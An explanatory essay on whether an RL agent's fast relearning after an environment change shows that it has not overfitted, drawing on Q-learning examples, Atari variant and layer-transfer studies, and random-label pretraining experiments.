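# Does Fast Relearning Show That a Reinforcement Learning Agent Has Not Overfitted?

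## The inference from fast relearning, and the terms for testing it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The world it acts in, often a video game or a simulated robot, is called the environment. An agent that performs well where it trained may have learned something that holds for many similar tasks. It may also have overfitted, which means it fitted itself to details of the one environment it trained in. One way to check is to change the environment and train the agent further. If the agent soon performs well again, it is natural to conclude that it had learned something transferable and had not overfitted.

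An agent relearns fast if it reaches a set level of performance in the modified environment with less further training than a new agent needs. The new agent, called the from-scratch baseline, starts from random settings and trains only in the modified environment.

### How an agent learns

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening page of a tutorial on reinforcement learning, describes an agent that observes the state of its environment at each step, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that marks how good the current situation is. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single game. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The value of a state is the total reward expected from starting there and following a given policy. Value estimates help because rewards often come late. A good chess move may not win the game until thirty moves later, but an agent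 with a good estimate of the resulting position's value can learn from the move without waiting for the end.

In a small environment, an agent can store its values in a table with a separate entry for each state, so changing one entry doesn't affect the others. A game screen has far too many possible states for this, so most modern agents use a neural network, which calculates a value or a choice of action from what the agent observes. Training gradually adjusts the network's weights, the many numbers used in this calculation. The network uses the same weights for every state, so an update made in one state also changes the agent's behavior in others. Any head start a retrained agent has over a new one comes from starting with the weights from its first training instead of random weights.

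### Overfitting in an agent and in a classifier

The idea of overfitting comes from supervised learning, where a typical program is a classifier that sorts images into categories. Its developers train it on one set of labeled images and test it on another set from the same source. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, define the classifier's generalization error as its average error on the test images minus its average error on the training images. If the difference is large, the classifier has overfitted. A classifier that has merely memorized its training images will do badly on the test images, so its developers will notice the overfitting.

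An agent usually faces no such check. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) point out in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that researchers using the most common benchmarks customarily train and test in the same environments. An agent that had memorized those environments would also score highly. Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the simulators. A simulator is a fixed program whose only noise comes from a random seed, a number that determines the starting conditions. With enough training on a given seed, the agent exhausts that noise, and memorization becomes, in their word, "inevitable".

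To address this, they split the seeds so that an agent trains on some starting conditions and is tested on others. Its generalization error is its average return (total reward per episode) on the training conditions minus its average return on the new ones. They call success on new seeds of the same simulator within-task generalization, and success after a change to the simulator's settings out-of-task generalization. A modified environment tests out-of-task generalization, which is harder.

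In one of their tasks, a simulated arm throws a ball at whichever of five boxes is the current target. With a single training seed, the agent first found a simple policy that also did slightly better on the test seeds. As training continued, it overfitted to that seed and its test performance fell. They also randomly scrambled the rewards in parts of a pole-balancing task. The agent learned the scrambled rewards when it had one training seed, but with 100 seeds it had too much to memorize and learned the true reward instead, until the scrambling left no true reward to learn.

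An agent can lose all of its skill outside its training environment. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports that agents trained on one level of the game Zelda came close to the maximum score on that level, but on other levels often scored below a policy that picks actions at random.

### Why quick recovery looks like good evidence

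If an agent has only memorized, its weights encode just which action to take at each point of one particular game. Once the game changes, those responses are either wrong or never come up. The agent should then need about as much further training as a new agent, or more, since it has old responses to unlearn. Now suppose that the trained agent instead recovers in a tenth of the time a new agent takes. The two differ only in their weights, so something in the trained agent's weights was useful in the modified environment. Those weights came from the training environment, so the agent must have learned something that the two environments share, which is what transferable learning means.

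A more theoretical argument also links learning speed to generalization. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) starts from the intuition that a model is likely to do well on new data if an update based on one batch of training examples also improves its predictions on the other examples. An agent whose network treats similar situations alike learns more from each update, because what it learns about one ledge in a platform game applies to the next. It should therefore learn quickly in any environment with the same structure.

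Relearning can also seem a fairer test than immediate success, because even a skilled human player will fail a few times if a game swaps the jump and fire buttons. The Sonic Benchmark, which Cobbe and colleagues describe as the most direct inspiration for their own work, allows some relearning. Agents can train for any length of time on one set of *Sonic the Hedgehog* levels, then for another million timesteps on the test levels. The scores therefore combine what the agent had already learned with what it learned on the test levels.

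The claim that a memorizing agent would have to start again is doubtful. It holds only if the change makes everything the agent memorized useless, and most modifications leave much of the old environment unchanged. Agents can also learn quickly for other reasons. Cobbe and colleagues warn that faster learning on an unlimited supply of new levels does not always come with better generalization. For instance, well-chosen training settings can speed up learning but are less likely to improve generalization.

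### Measuring the head start

"Fast" can be defined in several ways. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, set out the measures that much of the later literature uses. Each compares two learning curves on the new task, one from an agent with earlier training and one from an agent without it. Jumpstart is the difference in performance at the start, before any further learning. Time to threshold is the amount of training an agent needs to reach a fixed score. Asymptotic performance, or final level, is the score at which the learning curve flattens out. Total reward is all the reward the agent collects during training, which equals the area under its learning curve.

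These can conflict. The scores below are invented; between the columns they change in a straight line.

| Million steps in the modified environment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained agent | 10 | 50 | 70 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| New agent | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 | 75 | 85 | 90 | 90 |

The jumpstart is zero, because both agents begin at 10. The retrained agent reaches a threshold of 50 after 1 million steps and the new agent after 3 million, so the retrained agent relearns three times as fast. Only the new agent reaches a threshold of 80, after 4.5 million steps. It also has the higher final level, 90 against 75. Which agent has the greater total reward depends on when the experimenter stops counting. After 6 million steps, the area under the retrained agent's curve is 387.5, against 315 for the new agent. After 12 million steps, the retrained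 agent is behind, with 837.5 against 855. An agent might produce such a curve if an old habit worked tolerably well in the modified environment and kept it from finding a better one. If a paper reported only the time to reach 50, the result would look like a clear success.

Taylor and Stone conclude that no single measure fully describes the benefit of transfer, and they recommend using several. Jumpstart does not measure learning, any threshold is to some degree arbitrary, and it can be hard to tell whether an agent has really reached its final level of performance. They also discuss a transfer ratio, which is the extra area under the curve with transfer divided by the area under the curve without it. This ratio depends on where the reward scale has its zero. In their example the areas are 1,000 and 500, so the ratio is 1. If both agents got one extra point in each of 500 episodes, whatever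 they did, the areas would be 1,500 and 1,000 and the ratio would drop to 0.5.

Real results conflict in the same way. *Visual Transfer between Atari Games using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports four transfer runs and a from-scratch baseline. None of the four had a jumpstart. The baseline took 435 epochs (rounds of training) to reach the threshold score, while two of the transfer runs took 357 and 319. The faster of these two collected less total reward, 65,376 compared with 74,932. The other two transfer runs took 746 and 872 epochs, so earlier training slowed their learning, an effect called negative transfer. Similar measures are still in use. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis on agents that share experience, compares final levels and performance after a fixed number of episodes.

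The tester must also choose whether to count the earlier training time. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) uses the term weak transfer when only time spent training on the new task counts, and strong transfer when time spent on the old task counts too. Someone who wants to save computing time should count both. Weak transfer is the right setting for testing overfitting, because the test concerns what the agent has learned, not how much training it needed.

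### A lookup table that relearns quickly

An agent small enough to work out by hand shows how speed and generalization come apart. Q-learning is a standard method in which the agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, its estimate of the reward to come after taking a in s. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes the entry by the rule

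Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and the step size α determines how far the entry moves. With α = 1, the update replaces the old entry with r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which looks only one step ahead.

Suppose an agent starts in cell 1 of a ten-cell corridor, walks straight ahead in every episode, and earns a reward of 1 for stepping out of cell 10. All values start at zero, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. In episode 1, the agent gets no reward until the last step, so only cell 10 gets a value, which is 1. In episode 2, cell 9 gets 0.9, which is γ times the value of cell 10. Value spreads back one cell per episode, so the start cell gets its value, about 0.39, in episode 10. Value might spread faster if the agent could turn back partway.

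If four new cells replace the first four and join the old path at cell 5, the table has no values for the new cells but keeps its values for cells 5 to 10. The last new cell leads to cell 5, so it gets a value in the first episode of relearning. The start cell gets its value in episode 4. A new agent in the same corridor would need ten episodes, so the old agent relearns 2.5 times as fast.

This agent cannot generalize. No entry in its table has any bearing on another, and it has no representation of a corridor or of moving toward a goal. If the experimenter renames all ten cells without changing the layout, every entry becomes useless, so the agent needs ten episodes again and loses its speed-up. The renaming would not affect an agent that had learned to keep walking until it found the reward.

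The table did transfer six correct values, so the inference from fast relearning is sound in the narrow sense that something carried over. But people usually draw a larger conclusion, that the agent would cope with other related environments, and the renamed corridor is a counterexample. The speed-up depended on how much of the old corridor the experimenter had kept. It would have been tenfold with one new cell at the start, and about 1.1-fold with nine.

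The speed-up also depended on where the change fell. Suppose the experimenter keeps the first six cells and replaces the four nearest the reward. The start cell still has its old value, which is also correct for the new corridor. But cell 6 now leads to a cell with no value, so the first episode resets it to zero. The next episode resets cell 5, and the resets reach the start cell in episode 6. The true values spread back from the reward at their usual pace and don't reach the start cell until episode 10. There is therefore no speed-up, even though the change is the same size as before, four cells of ten.

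Old values can even be worse than none. Suppose the reward moves to the end of a new branch that opens at cell 1, and the agent always takes the action with the highest value. It walks down the old corridor and finds no reward, which resets the value of cell 10 to zero. It repeats this walk for ten episodes, losing one value each time, until the old direction has no higher value than the new one. An agent with an empty table would have tried the branch about half the time from its first episode.

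### How much a fast recovery should count

The table agent is a toy, though Atari experiments have found overfitted neural-network agents that also relearn faster than new ones. So it is not enough to ask whether transferable learning would lead to fast relearning. Overfitting might lead to it as well, and the weight of the evidence depends on how the two probabilities compare:

P(fast relearning | transferable) ÷ P(fast relearning | overfitted)

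This is a likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the odds of transferable learning after the test equal the odds before the test multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose, using invented values, that an agent with transferable learning has a 0.9 chance of relearning fast in each of two experiments. In the first, an overfitted agent has a 0.7 chance because the modification leaves most of the environment unchanged. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so someone who began with even odds should end with a 56% probability that the agent has transferable learning. In the second, the overfitted agent's chance is only 0.1, so the ratio is 9 and the same person should end at 90%, even though the agent's recovery could look identical in both experiments.

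Slow relearning is also informative, sometimes more so than fast relearning. If the chance of a fast recovery is 0.9 with transferable learning and 0.7 without it, the chances of a slow recovery are 0.1 and 0.3, and a slow recovery should lower even odds of transferable learning to 25%. An experiment can therefore provide moderate evidence against transferable learning even if it could provide almost none for it. However, slow relearning can have causes other than overfitting. Lyle found that networks can lose their ability to adapt to new targets over the course of reinforcement learning, so an agent with useful knowledge may still be slow to build on it.

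Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, and real agents are seldom entirely good or entirely overfitted, but the rule is still useful for designing a test. The main way to improve a test is to choose a modification after which an overfitted agent would probably not recover quickly. Raising the chance that a good agent recovers quickly helps little, because that chance is often high already. In the corridor, replacing the first four cells is a poor choice because the table agent is certain to relearn faster than a new one. Renaming every cell is much better because it removes the table agent's advantage entirely, while an agent that had learned to walk toward the reward would keep all of its own.

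## Atari game variants: overfitted agents that relearn faster than new ones

How strongly fast relearning suggests that an agent has not overfitted depends on how often overfitted agents also relearn fast. Measuring this requires retraining agents that have clearly overfitted. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) did this with Atari games in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*. They tested each trained agent on altered versions of its game, first with no further training (a zero-shot test) and then with a long period of retraining, and compared the results with those of new agents.

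### Variants built into the cartridges

Many cartridges for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, held several versions of the same game, which players selected with a mode switch and a difficulty switch. The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for training agents on these games, offers 414 such variants of 48 games. The console had 128 bytes of working memory, so the variants of a game could not differ much. Game designers made the changes to entertain players, so researchers did not pick them to suit a hypothesis about agents.

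Farebrother and colleagues used 13 variants of four games. They label each by its switches: m0d0, the default, is mode 0 at difficulty 0.

- In *Freeway*, a chicken crosses a busy road and scores a point each time it reaches the top of the screen. Mode 1 adds vehicles, including buses, and makes them faster. Mode 4 keeps the default vehicles but lets some of them speed up and slow down. At difficulty 0 a collision knocks the chicken back one lane, and at difficulty 1 it sends the chicken back to the start.
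- In *HERO*, the player moves through a series of mazes to rescue trapped miners. The modes differ in where the game begins. The default starts at level 1 and mode 1 at level 5, and mode 2 starts later still.
- In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Mode 12 hides the bricks, which flash into view only when the ball hits one.
- In *Space Invaders*, the player shoots at rows of aliens from behind three shields. Mode 1 makes the shields slide from side to side, mode 9 hides the aliens until a shot lands, and difficulty 1 widens the player's ship, which makes it easier to hit.

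A person who plays one variant well could play most of the others right away. In *Freeway*, for example, "go up and avoid the cars" is a good policy in every variant.

### How a DQN agent learns

The agents used DQN (deep Q-network), an early and well-known deep reinforcement learning method that replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network. The network takes recent screen images as input and outputs a value for each of the 18 joystick actions. Its first three layers are convolutional and detect visual patterns, the fourth combines those patterns, and the fifth computes the action values.

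For each recorded step, the method calculates the target toward which Q-learning would move a table entry,

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

and adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the squared error (y − Q(s, a; θ))². The symbol θ⁻ stands for an older copy of the weights, which the method refreshes only occasionally so that the targets don't shift with every update. The agent also keeps its last million steps in a memory, called a replay buffer, and learns from random samples of it, because consecutive screens are too alike to make good training data.

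The agent sometimes acts at random to discover what works. In this study, it began with entirely random actions and reduced their share to 1% over the first million frames. Random play matters a great deal in a game with rare rewards, because until the agent finds a reward, r is zero at every step and the targets contain no information about which actions are good.

### Signs of overfitting in Freeway

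Farebrother and colleagues trained agents for 50 million frames, or about 230 hours of play at normal speed, on the default variant of each game. They repeated every experiment five times and averaged each score over 100 games. The software made the agent repeat its previous action a quarter of the time, so an agent could not succeed by memorizing a fixed sequence of button presses.

The default *Freeway* agents averaged 31.4 crossings per game. In m4d0, where the only change is that some cars vary their speed, the same agents averaged 15.8, about half of what new agents reached there after 50 million frames. In m1d0, which has heavier traffic, they averaged 0.2, while an agent that only held the single best action (presumably "up") would have scored 5.0.

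A low score on a harder variant does not by itself prove overfitting, so the researchers saved a copy of each agent every 500,000 frames and ran it in the other variants. In m1d0 and m1d1, the scores rose and then fell as training on the default continued. The agents had learned something useful for heavier traffic early in training and then lost it. In m4d0, the scores levelled off without falling. The other three games showed no clear rise and fall, although their zero-shot scores were also poor. The *HERO* agents often reached level 3 or 4 of the default game but scored only 82.1 when started at level 5, which introduces few new elements. The researchers suspect that these agents had memorized routes through the early mazes.

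Agents trained with newer methods have the same weakness. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 15 rebuilt Atari games. The agents usually scored lower on modified versions, even when the modification made the game simpler.

### Retraining the same agents

Next, Farebrother and colleagues fine-tuned the default agents by training them for another 50 million frames in each variant, starting from their existing weights. The from-scratch baseline trained for the same number of frames in the variant. All scores below are averages over five runs.

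| Variant | Default agent, zero-shot | Fine-tuned, 10M frames | New agent, 10M frames | Fine-tuned, 50M frames | New agent, 50M frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway m1d0 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 22.5 | 4.8 |
| Freeway m1d1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 17.4 | 0.0 |
| Freeway m4d0 | 15.8 | 20.8 | 4.4 | 31.4 | 29.9 |
| HERO m1d0 | 82.1 | 220.7 | 326.9 | 496.7 | 1,425.2 |
| HERO m2d0 | 33.9 | 74.4 | 116.3 | 92.5 | 326.1 |
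| Breakout m12d0 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 17.7 | 69.1 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders m1d0 | 258.9 | 617.8 | 203.6 | 926.1 | 753.6 |
| Space Invaders m1d1 | 140.4 | 482.6 | 193.6 | 799.4 | 698.5 |
| Space Invaders m9d0 | 179.0 | 354.8 | 173.0 | 574.1 | 518.0 |

*Freeway* m1d0 is the clearest counterexample to the idea that fast relearning shows an agent has not overfitted. The agent's score on this variant rose and then collapsed during the first training, which shows that it had overfitted. It was useless on the variant when retraining began, but after 50 million frames it scored 22.5, against 4.8 for a new agent. Someone who saw only those two scores would conclude that the first training had taught the agent to handle traffic in general.

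Farebrother and colleagues offer a more modest explanation. An agent that moves at random very rarely scores in mode 1, because the chicken has to get through every lane first. The old weights probably biased the agent toward going up, so it reached the top more often, saw more rewards and learned sooner. They compare this to optimistic initialization, in which an agent starts with value estimates that are too high and keeps trying actions until experience lowers those estimates.

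Even the low zero-shot score of 0.2 is compatible with this. A game of *Freeway* lasts 2 minutes and 16 seconds, or about 8,000 frames, so 10 million frames contain more than 1,200 games. An agent that crosses once in five games would collect over 240 rewards in that time without improving, while the new agents still scored about zero after 10 million frames.

The new agents' scores also suggest that the fine-tuned agents were compared with agents that had mostly not begun to learn. The new agents averaged 4.8, with a standard deviation of 9.3. Scores cannot fall below zero, so a spread that large probably means that most of them scored almost nothing while one or so found the reward and learned to play well. Their average was also no better than the score from holding one action throughout.

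In *HERO*, by contrast, the retrained agents scored lower than new ones. In m1d0 they scored 496.7 and the new agents 1,425.2, but this is weak evidence because the standard deviations are 362.8 and 1,755.1. With five runs each, the gap is only slightly larger than one standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. The evidence from m2d0 is stronger, since the retrained agents scored 92.5 and the new ones 326.1, a gap of almost four standard errors. In *Breakout*, the default agents' policy worked passably in the variant, scoring 43.4 with no retraining, but 10 million frames of retraining lowered their score to 11.5, below that of new agents. They needed the remaining 40 million frames to catch up.

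### What regularization changed

The same study also contains good evidence for using relearning speed as a measure. Farebrother and colleagues trained more default agents with regularization, a family of methods that make a network less likely to fit details. They combined dropout with L2 regularization. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each update, in this case 5% of those in the convolutional layers and 10% of those in the fourth layer, so that the network can't rely on just a few of them. L2 regularization keeps the weights small by adding a penalty to the training error proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

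Regularization lowered scores on the default games, from 31.4 to 25.9 in *Freeway* and from 72.5 to 34.1 in *Breakout*, but it made relearning much faster. After 10 million frames in *Freeway* m1d0, the regularized agents scored 20.2 and the ordinary ones 2.9. After 50 million frames in *HERO* m1d0, the regularized agents scored 4,104.6 and the ordinary ones 496.7. The regularized agents scored higher in all nine variants after both 10 million and 50 million frames.

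This comparison is easier to interpret than one with a new agent. Both sets of agents had trained for equally long on the same default game, and both retrained in the same variant. Any speed-up that comes merely from earlier training, or from overlap between the two variants, should therefore be about equal for both. Any remaining difference in relearning speed is mostly due to regularization, the only thing that differed.

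The *Freeway* comparison between the regularized and ordinary agents could still be misleading. The regularized agents scored 5.8 in m1d0 before any retraining, so from the start they received rewards almost thirty times as often as the ordinary agents. An agent that always repeats one action gets about the same score, so a stronger tendency to go up could explain it. The researchers also chose the strength of the regularization partly by its zero-shot scores on m1d0 and m4d0, which may make the *Freeway* results look better than they should.

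*HERO* has neither problem. The zero-shot scores in m1d0 were 116.8 with regularization and 82.1 without, which is no real difference given standard deviations of 76.0 and 89.3. After retraining, the scores of the two kinds of agent differed by a factor of eight. The runs again varied widely (the regularized agents' standard deviation was 2,192.8), but the gap is still more than three standard errors. A difference in what the agents had learned therefore showed up in relearning that was not visible in the zero-shot test. It took a long time to appear. After 10 million frames the scores were only 322.5 with regularization and 220.7 without, compared with 326.9 for a new agent.

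A ranking of two agents can also be right when both did badly. In *HERO* m2d0, the regularized agents scored 211.0 and the ordinary ones 92.5, but new agents scored 326.1.

### Which layers carry the head start

If the *Freeway* agents relearned quickly because of a habit of going up, the benefit should come mainly from the last layer, which sets the action values. If they had learned to see the road better, it should come from the early layers. Farebrother and colleagues ran a relevant experiment, though they designed it for another purpose. They kept only the early layers of the regularized networks, gave the other layers random weights and retrained the whole network. These are the scores after 50 million frames.

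| Variant | New agent | Kept 3 layers | Kept 4 layers | Kept all 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway m1d0 | 4.8 | 0.7 | 4.9 | 25.4 |
| Space Invaders m1d0 | 753.6 | 998.1 | 989.6 | 1,033.5 |
| HERO m2d0 | 326.1 | 455.2 | 307.6 | 211.0 |

In *Freeway* m1d0, the head start disappeared without the trained last layer, and an agent that kept the other four layers learned no faster than one that started from random weights. This fits the explanation that the old preferences among actions led the agent to the rewards, and that its visual features contributed little without them. It does not prove that the preference was as simple as "go up". A direct test would give a new agent only a bias toward moving up and see whether it learned as fast as the agent that kept all five layers.

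In *Space Invaders*, by contrast, the three visual layers alone produced almost nine tenths of the improvement over a new agent. These scores suggest that the default agents had learned something about the look of the game that was also useful in the variant. Yet in m1d1 and m9d0, the ordinary default agents' zero-shot scores were no higher than what one fixed action would earn (about 181 and 175). A zero-shot test alone would have missed that learning, so failing one does not mean that an agent has nothing to transfer.

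In *HERO* m2d0, the agents did worse the more layers they kept. The early layers may have helped, while the later ones may have interfered because they encoded behavior suited to the first mazes. The scores vary too much between runs to be sure.

In *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, Tyo and Lipton moved network layers between agents for three different games, *Berzerk*, *Krull* and *River Raid*. The agents used Rainbow, an improved form of DQN. Tyo and Lipton copied the first two or first four of a trained network's five layers into a new network, and either froze the copied layers or let them keep learning. The 111 trials took over 35 days.

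The outcome depended mostly on the game the agent moved to. In *Krull*, agents with trainable copied layers learned faster and scored higher than a new agent, whichever game the layers came from. In *River Raid*, a new agent learned faster and reached a higher final score than any of these agents. In *Berzerk*, copied layers made almost no difference, even when four of the five layers came from an agent that had already mastered *Berzerk*. Layers from *Berzerk* helped in *Krull*, but not the reverse.

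In *Berzerk*, copying features learned in the same game did not speed up learning, so slow relearning does not necessarily mean that an agent's features are poor. Tyo and Lipton conclude that the hard part of *Berzerk* is learning what to do, while in *Krull* a large part of the work is learning to interpret the screen. An agent with excellent visual features would therefore relearn quickly in *Krull* and slowly in *Berzerk*. Something similar happens outside Atari. In the simulated robot-arm tasks of *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents that retrained on a task they had already trained on had no especially large advantage over new ones.

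The failure in *River Raid* was stranger, because a good solution existed. The agents had four frozen layers copied from an earlier *River Raid* agent and only had to learn the last layer. The original agent's last layer would have worked, but none of them learned a good one. Sathish, Goyal and Diddigi (2025), in *Learning Distinguishable Representations in Deep Q-Networks for Linear Transfer*, suggest one way this can happen. They found that an ordinary DQN can end up with very similar internal features for different game states. The original last layer has adjusted to the small differences between them, but a new last layer has trouble telling the states apart. When they penalized this similarity during the first training, the features became easier to reuse, including in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari-like games. An agent can therefore learn useful features that are hard to reuse,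 and its relearning speed will then understate how much it has learned.

### Larger tests with newer agents

Evidence from four games and one learning method is limited. In *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) tested all 72 variants of *Space Invaders*, *Breakout* and *Freeway* with a later version of Rainbow. They trained agents for 200 million steps on each game's default variant, then fine-tuned them for 10 million steps on each of the other variants. In most cases, the fine-tuned agents beat both the zero-shot score and the score of a new agent trained for 10 million steps.

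The size of the benefit varied widely. The effect of two changes to a game together was also not simply the sum of their separate effects. Some changes that look trivial mattered a lot. For example, the wider ship in *Space Invaders* was one of the strongest influences on zero-shot scores.

In Rusu and colleagues' experiments, new agents of this more capable kind reached a substantial score on *Freeway* variants within the 10 million steps. The large speed-up that Farebrother and colleagues measured in m1d0 was therefore partly due to DQN's difficulty finding rare rewards from a random start. The speed-up would have been smaller against a better new agent, even with the same old agent. However, Rusu and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each variant and reported only the three best agents, so a typical run may score lower.

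In *Investigating Multi-task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Taiga, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) instead trained agents on several variants of a game at once, then fine-tuned them on variants they had not seen. The agents used IMPALA, a method in which one part of the network chooses actions and another estimates future reward. When the total amount of initial training was held fixed, agents trained on more variants generalized better. This advantage could persist after 200 million frames of fine-tuning, four times the length of retraining in the DQN study.

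An earlier workshop version of that paper goes further. According to its abstract, varied training can give a larger advantage after fine-tuning than in the zero-shot test, and performance after fine-tuning may be the more appropriate way to evaluate generalization. The *HERO* and *Space Invaders* results partly support this. But the comparison is again between agents that differ only in their first training. People who argue that an agent did not overfit usually cite its speed-up over a new agent, and this comparison gives no reason to trust that evidence.

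A study from 2026 measured that speed-up and then checked how broad the resulting skill was. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on seven *Freeway* modes one after another, and on ten *Space Invaders* modes, with a million steps for each. Some agents kept their weights from mode to mode and others started afresh each time. The researchers measured the head start as forward transfer,

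(A − B) ÷ (1 − B)

where A is the area under the learning curve of the agent that kept its weights and B is the area for the agent that started afresh, with scores scaled so that the maximum area is 1. A value of 0 means no head start, and 1 means that the agent performed perfectly from the first step.

Agents that kept their weights relearned much faster in both games, with a forward transfer of 0.53 in *Freeway* and 0.65 in *Space Invaders*. At the end of each sequence, the researchers tested the final agent on all the modes it had trained on. In *Space Invaders*, the agents that kept their weights averaged 0.61, against 0.10 for those that had started afresh before the last mode. In *Freeway*, the averages were 0.21 and 0.16, a difference smaller than the standard errors of about 0.17. The *Freeway* agents had adapted quickly to one mode after another without learning a policy that worked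 across them.

The agents may have learned a shared policy and then lost it, since networks often forget old tasks as they learn new ones. A shared policy was certainly possible. Sun and colleagues propose a method that trains a second network on a small sample of recorded play from every mode so far, and that network averaged 0.90 over the same seven modes. Its forward transfer in *Freeway* was 0.68, only moderately higher than the 0.53 of the agents that ended up at 0.21.

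## Networks trained on random labels: memorising that speeds up later learning

The overfitted Atari agents had also played a real game for 50 million frames, so real skill may have contributed to their head start. A cleaner experiment would train an image classifier on photographs given labels such as "cat" or "truck" at random. No rule would then connect the images to their labels, so the network could only get the training labels right by memorising them. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, trained networks this way and then measured how quickly they learned from new images.

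### Memorizing first, then learning from new images

Their main example used VGG16, a convolutional network, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten categories. They gave 20,000 of the photographs random labels and trained the network on them. Then they replaced the output layer and trained the whole network on 25,000 different photographs, with either the real labels or new random ones. The baseline network was trained from scratch on only the second set. They didn't add flipped or shifted copies of the images, a common practice, because giving two versions of a picture the same label would teach the network that they show the same thing.

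In one configuration, with five random classes in the first stage, the pretrained networks learned the second set faster than new networks did. In another, with 50 random classes and somewhat larger initial weights, they learned it more slowly. The second configuration also had a shorter first stage and a slightly lower learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Each result is an average over 12 runs. In both configurations, the pretrained networks ended with lower test accuracy on real labels than new networks did, so in the first configuration the networks that learned faster also generalized worse.

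The speed-up on a second set of random labels is even stronger evidence. The new labels have no connection to the pictures or to the old labels, so a network has nothing to generalize and can only memorize them. Having memorized the first set still made it faster at memorizing the second.

Maennel and colleagues also trained more than 3,000 networks of three types, with randomly chosen settings, on CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet dataset. They measured speed by the area under the learning curve. Pretraining on random labels very often sped up later training and rarely slowed it. They compared each pretrained network with a new one with the same settings, so a new network with a better learning rate might have narrowed the gap.

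### Larger weights learn in larger steps

Part of the speed-up comes from growth in the network's weights. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, falls as the network becomes more confident in the right answer, and a network can become more confident just by enlarging its weights. Weights therefore tend to grow during training, and larger weights change how far each later update moves the network's output.

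In a network with input x, two weights w₁ and w₂, and output w₂w₁x, the gradient for each weight has the other weight as a factor. The gradient sets the size of the weight's update, so if both weights double, both updates double for the same error signal. Each update is also multiplied by a weight twice as large when the output is computed, so the output moves about four times as far. The effective learning rate has therefore risen, even though the nominal rate is the same.

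In *Transfusion* (2019), Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues tested how much such effects matter in medical imaging, where developers often start from a network trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They measured the mean and variance of the weights in each layer of a pretrained network, then gave a new network random weights with the same mean and variance in each layer. The new network had none of the visual features the old one had learned, but it still learned to read retinal photographs and chest x-rays considerably faster than a network with standard random weights.

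The copied statistics also helped when data was scarce. Raghu and colleagues scored networks by how reliably they ranked eyes with diabetic disease above eyes without it. With 10,000 training images, a standard new network scored 93.3%, one with only the copied means and variances scored 94.4%, and a fully pretrained one scored 94.8%. Copying the statistics gave nearly three quarters of the benefit of pretraining without any learned features. With the full set of about 250,000 images, the final scores hardly differed, at 96.4% for a new network and 96.7% for a pretrained one.

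Features learned from ImageNet sped up learning further, mainly through the lowest layers. Copying just the first layer gave the largest single reduction in the time to reach a score of 91%. But the network did equally well when the researchers filled that layer with artificial stripe detectors, called Gabor filters, so even this part of the speedup didn't depend on what ImageNet photographs show.

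To remove the effect of scale, Maennel and colleagues shrank each layer of their pretrained VGG16 networks until its weights had the same overall size as before training. This rescaling doesn't change which class the network predicts. The networks still learned faster, so scale could not be the whole explanation. They did not rescale ResNet18, another of the three network types, because they saw no obvious way to do so without changing its predictions. In one of their two sets of ImageNet experiments, only ResNet18 learned faster after pretraining, and larger weights may explain this.

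### What the first layer learns from meaningless labels

The rest of the speed-up came from the images themselves. Each unit in the first layer takes a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colors, or 27 numbers, and multiplies them by 27 weights, together called a filter. The patches vary more in some directions than in others. For example, neighboring pixels tend to be light or dark together, so overall brightness varies a lot while fine checkerboard patterns vary little. The principal components of the patches are the independent directions of variation, ordered by how much the patches vary along each.

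Maennel and colleagues proved that training on random labels aligns the first layer's weights with these directions. Let Σx be the covariance matrix of the inputs, which describes how the input values vary together, and let Σw be the same matrix for the trained weights. If the inputs follow a normal distribution centered on zero and the initial weights are equally likely to point in any direction, then the trained weights average zero and every eigenvector of Σx, or principal component, is also an eigenvector of Σw. This holds for any network architecture, learning rate and number of random classes, but it describes the average over many training runs, which a single network only approximates.

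The proof uses symmetry. Suppose every input is flipped along one principal component, so that bright patches become equally dark ones and everything else stays the same. Flipping changes neither the distribution of the inputs nor that of the initial weights. The labels are random, so they are no more closely tied to the original inputs than to the flipped ones. If training starts from flipped inputs and weights, every step mirrors the original step, and the final weights are flipped too. The distribution of trained weights is therefore also unchanged by flipping. But a flip reverses the sign of any correlation between the weights along that component and the weights along another. A correlation that stays the same when its sign reverses must be zero, so the weights along different components are uncorrelated, which is what alignment means.

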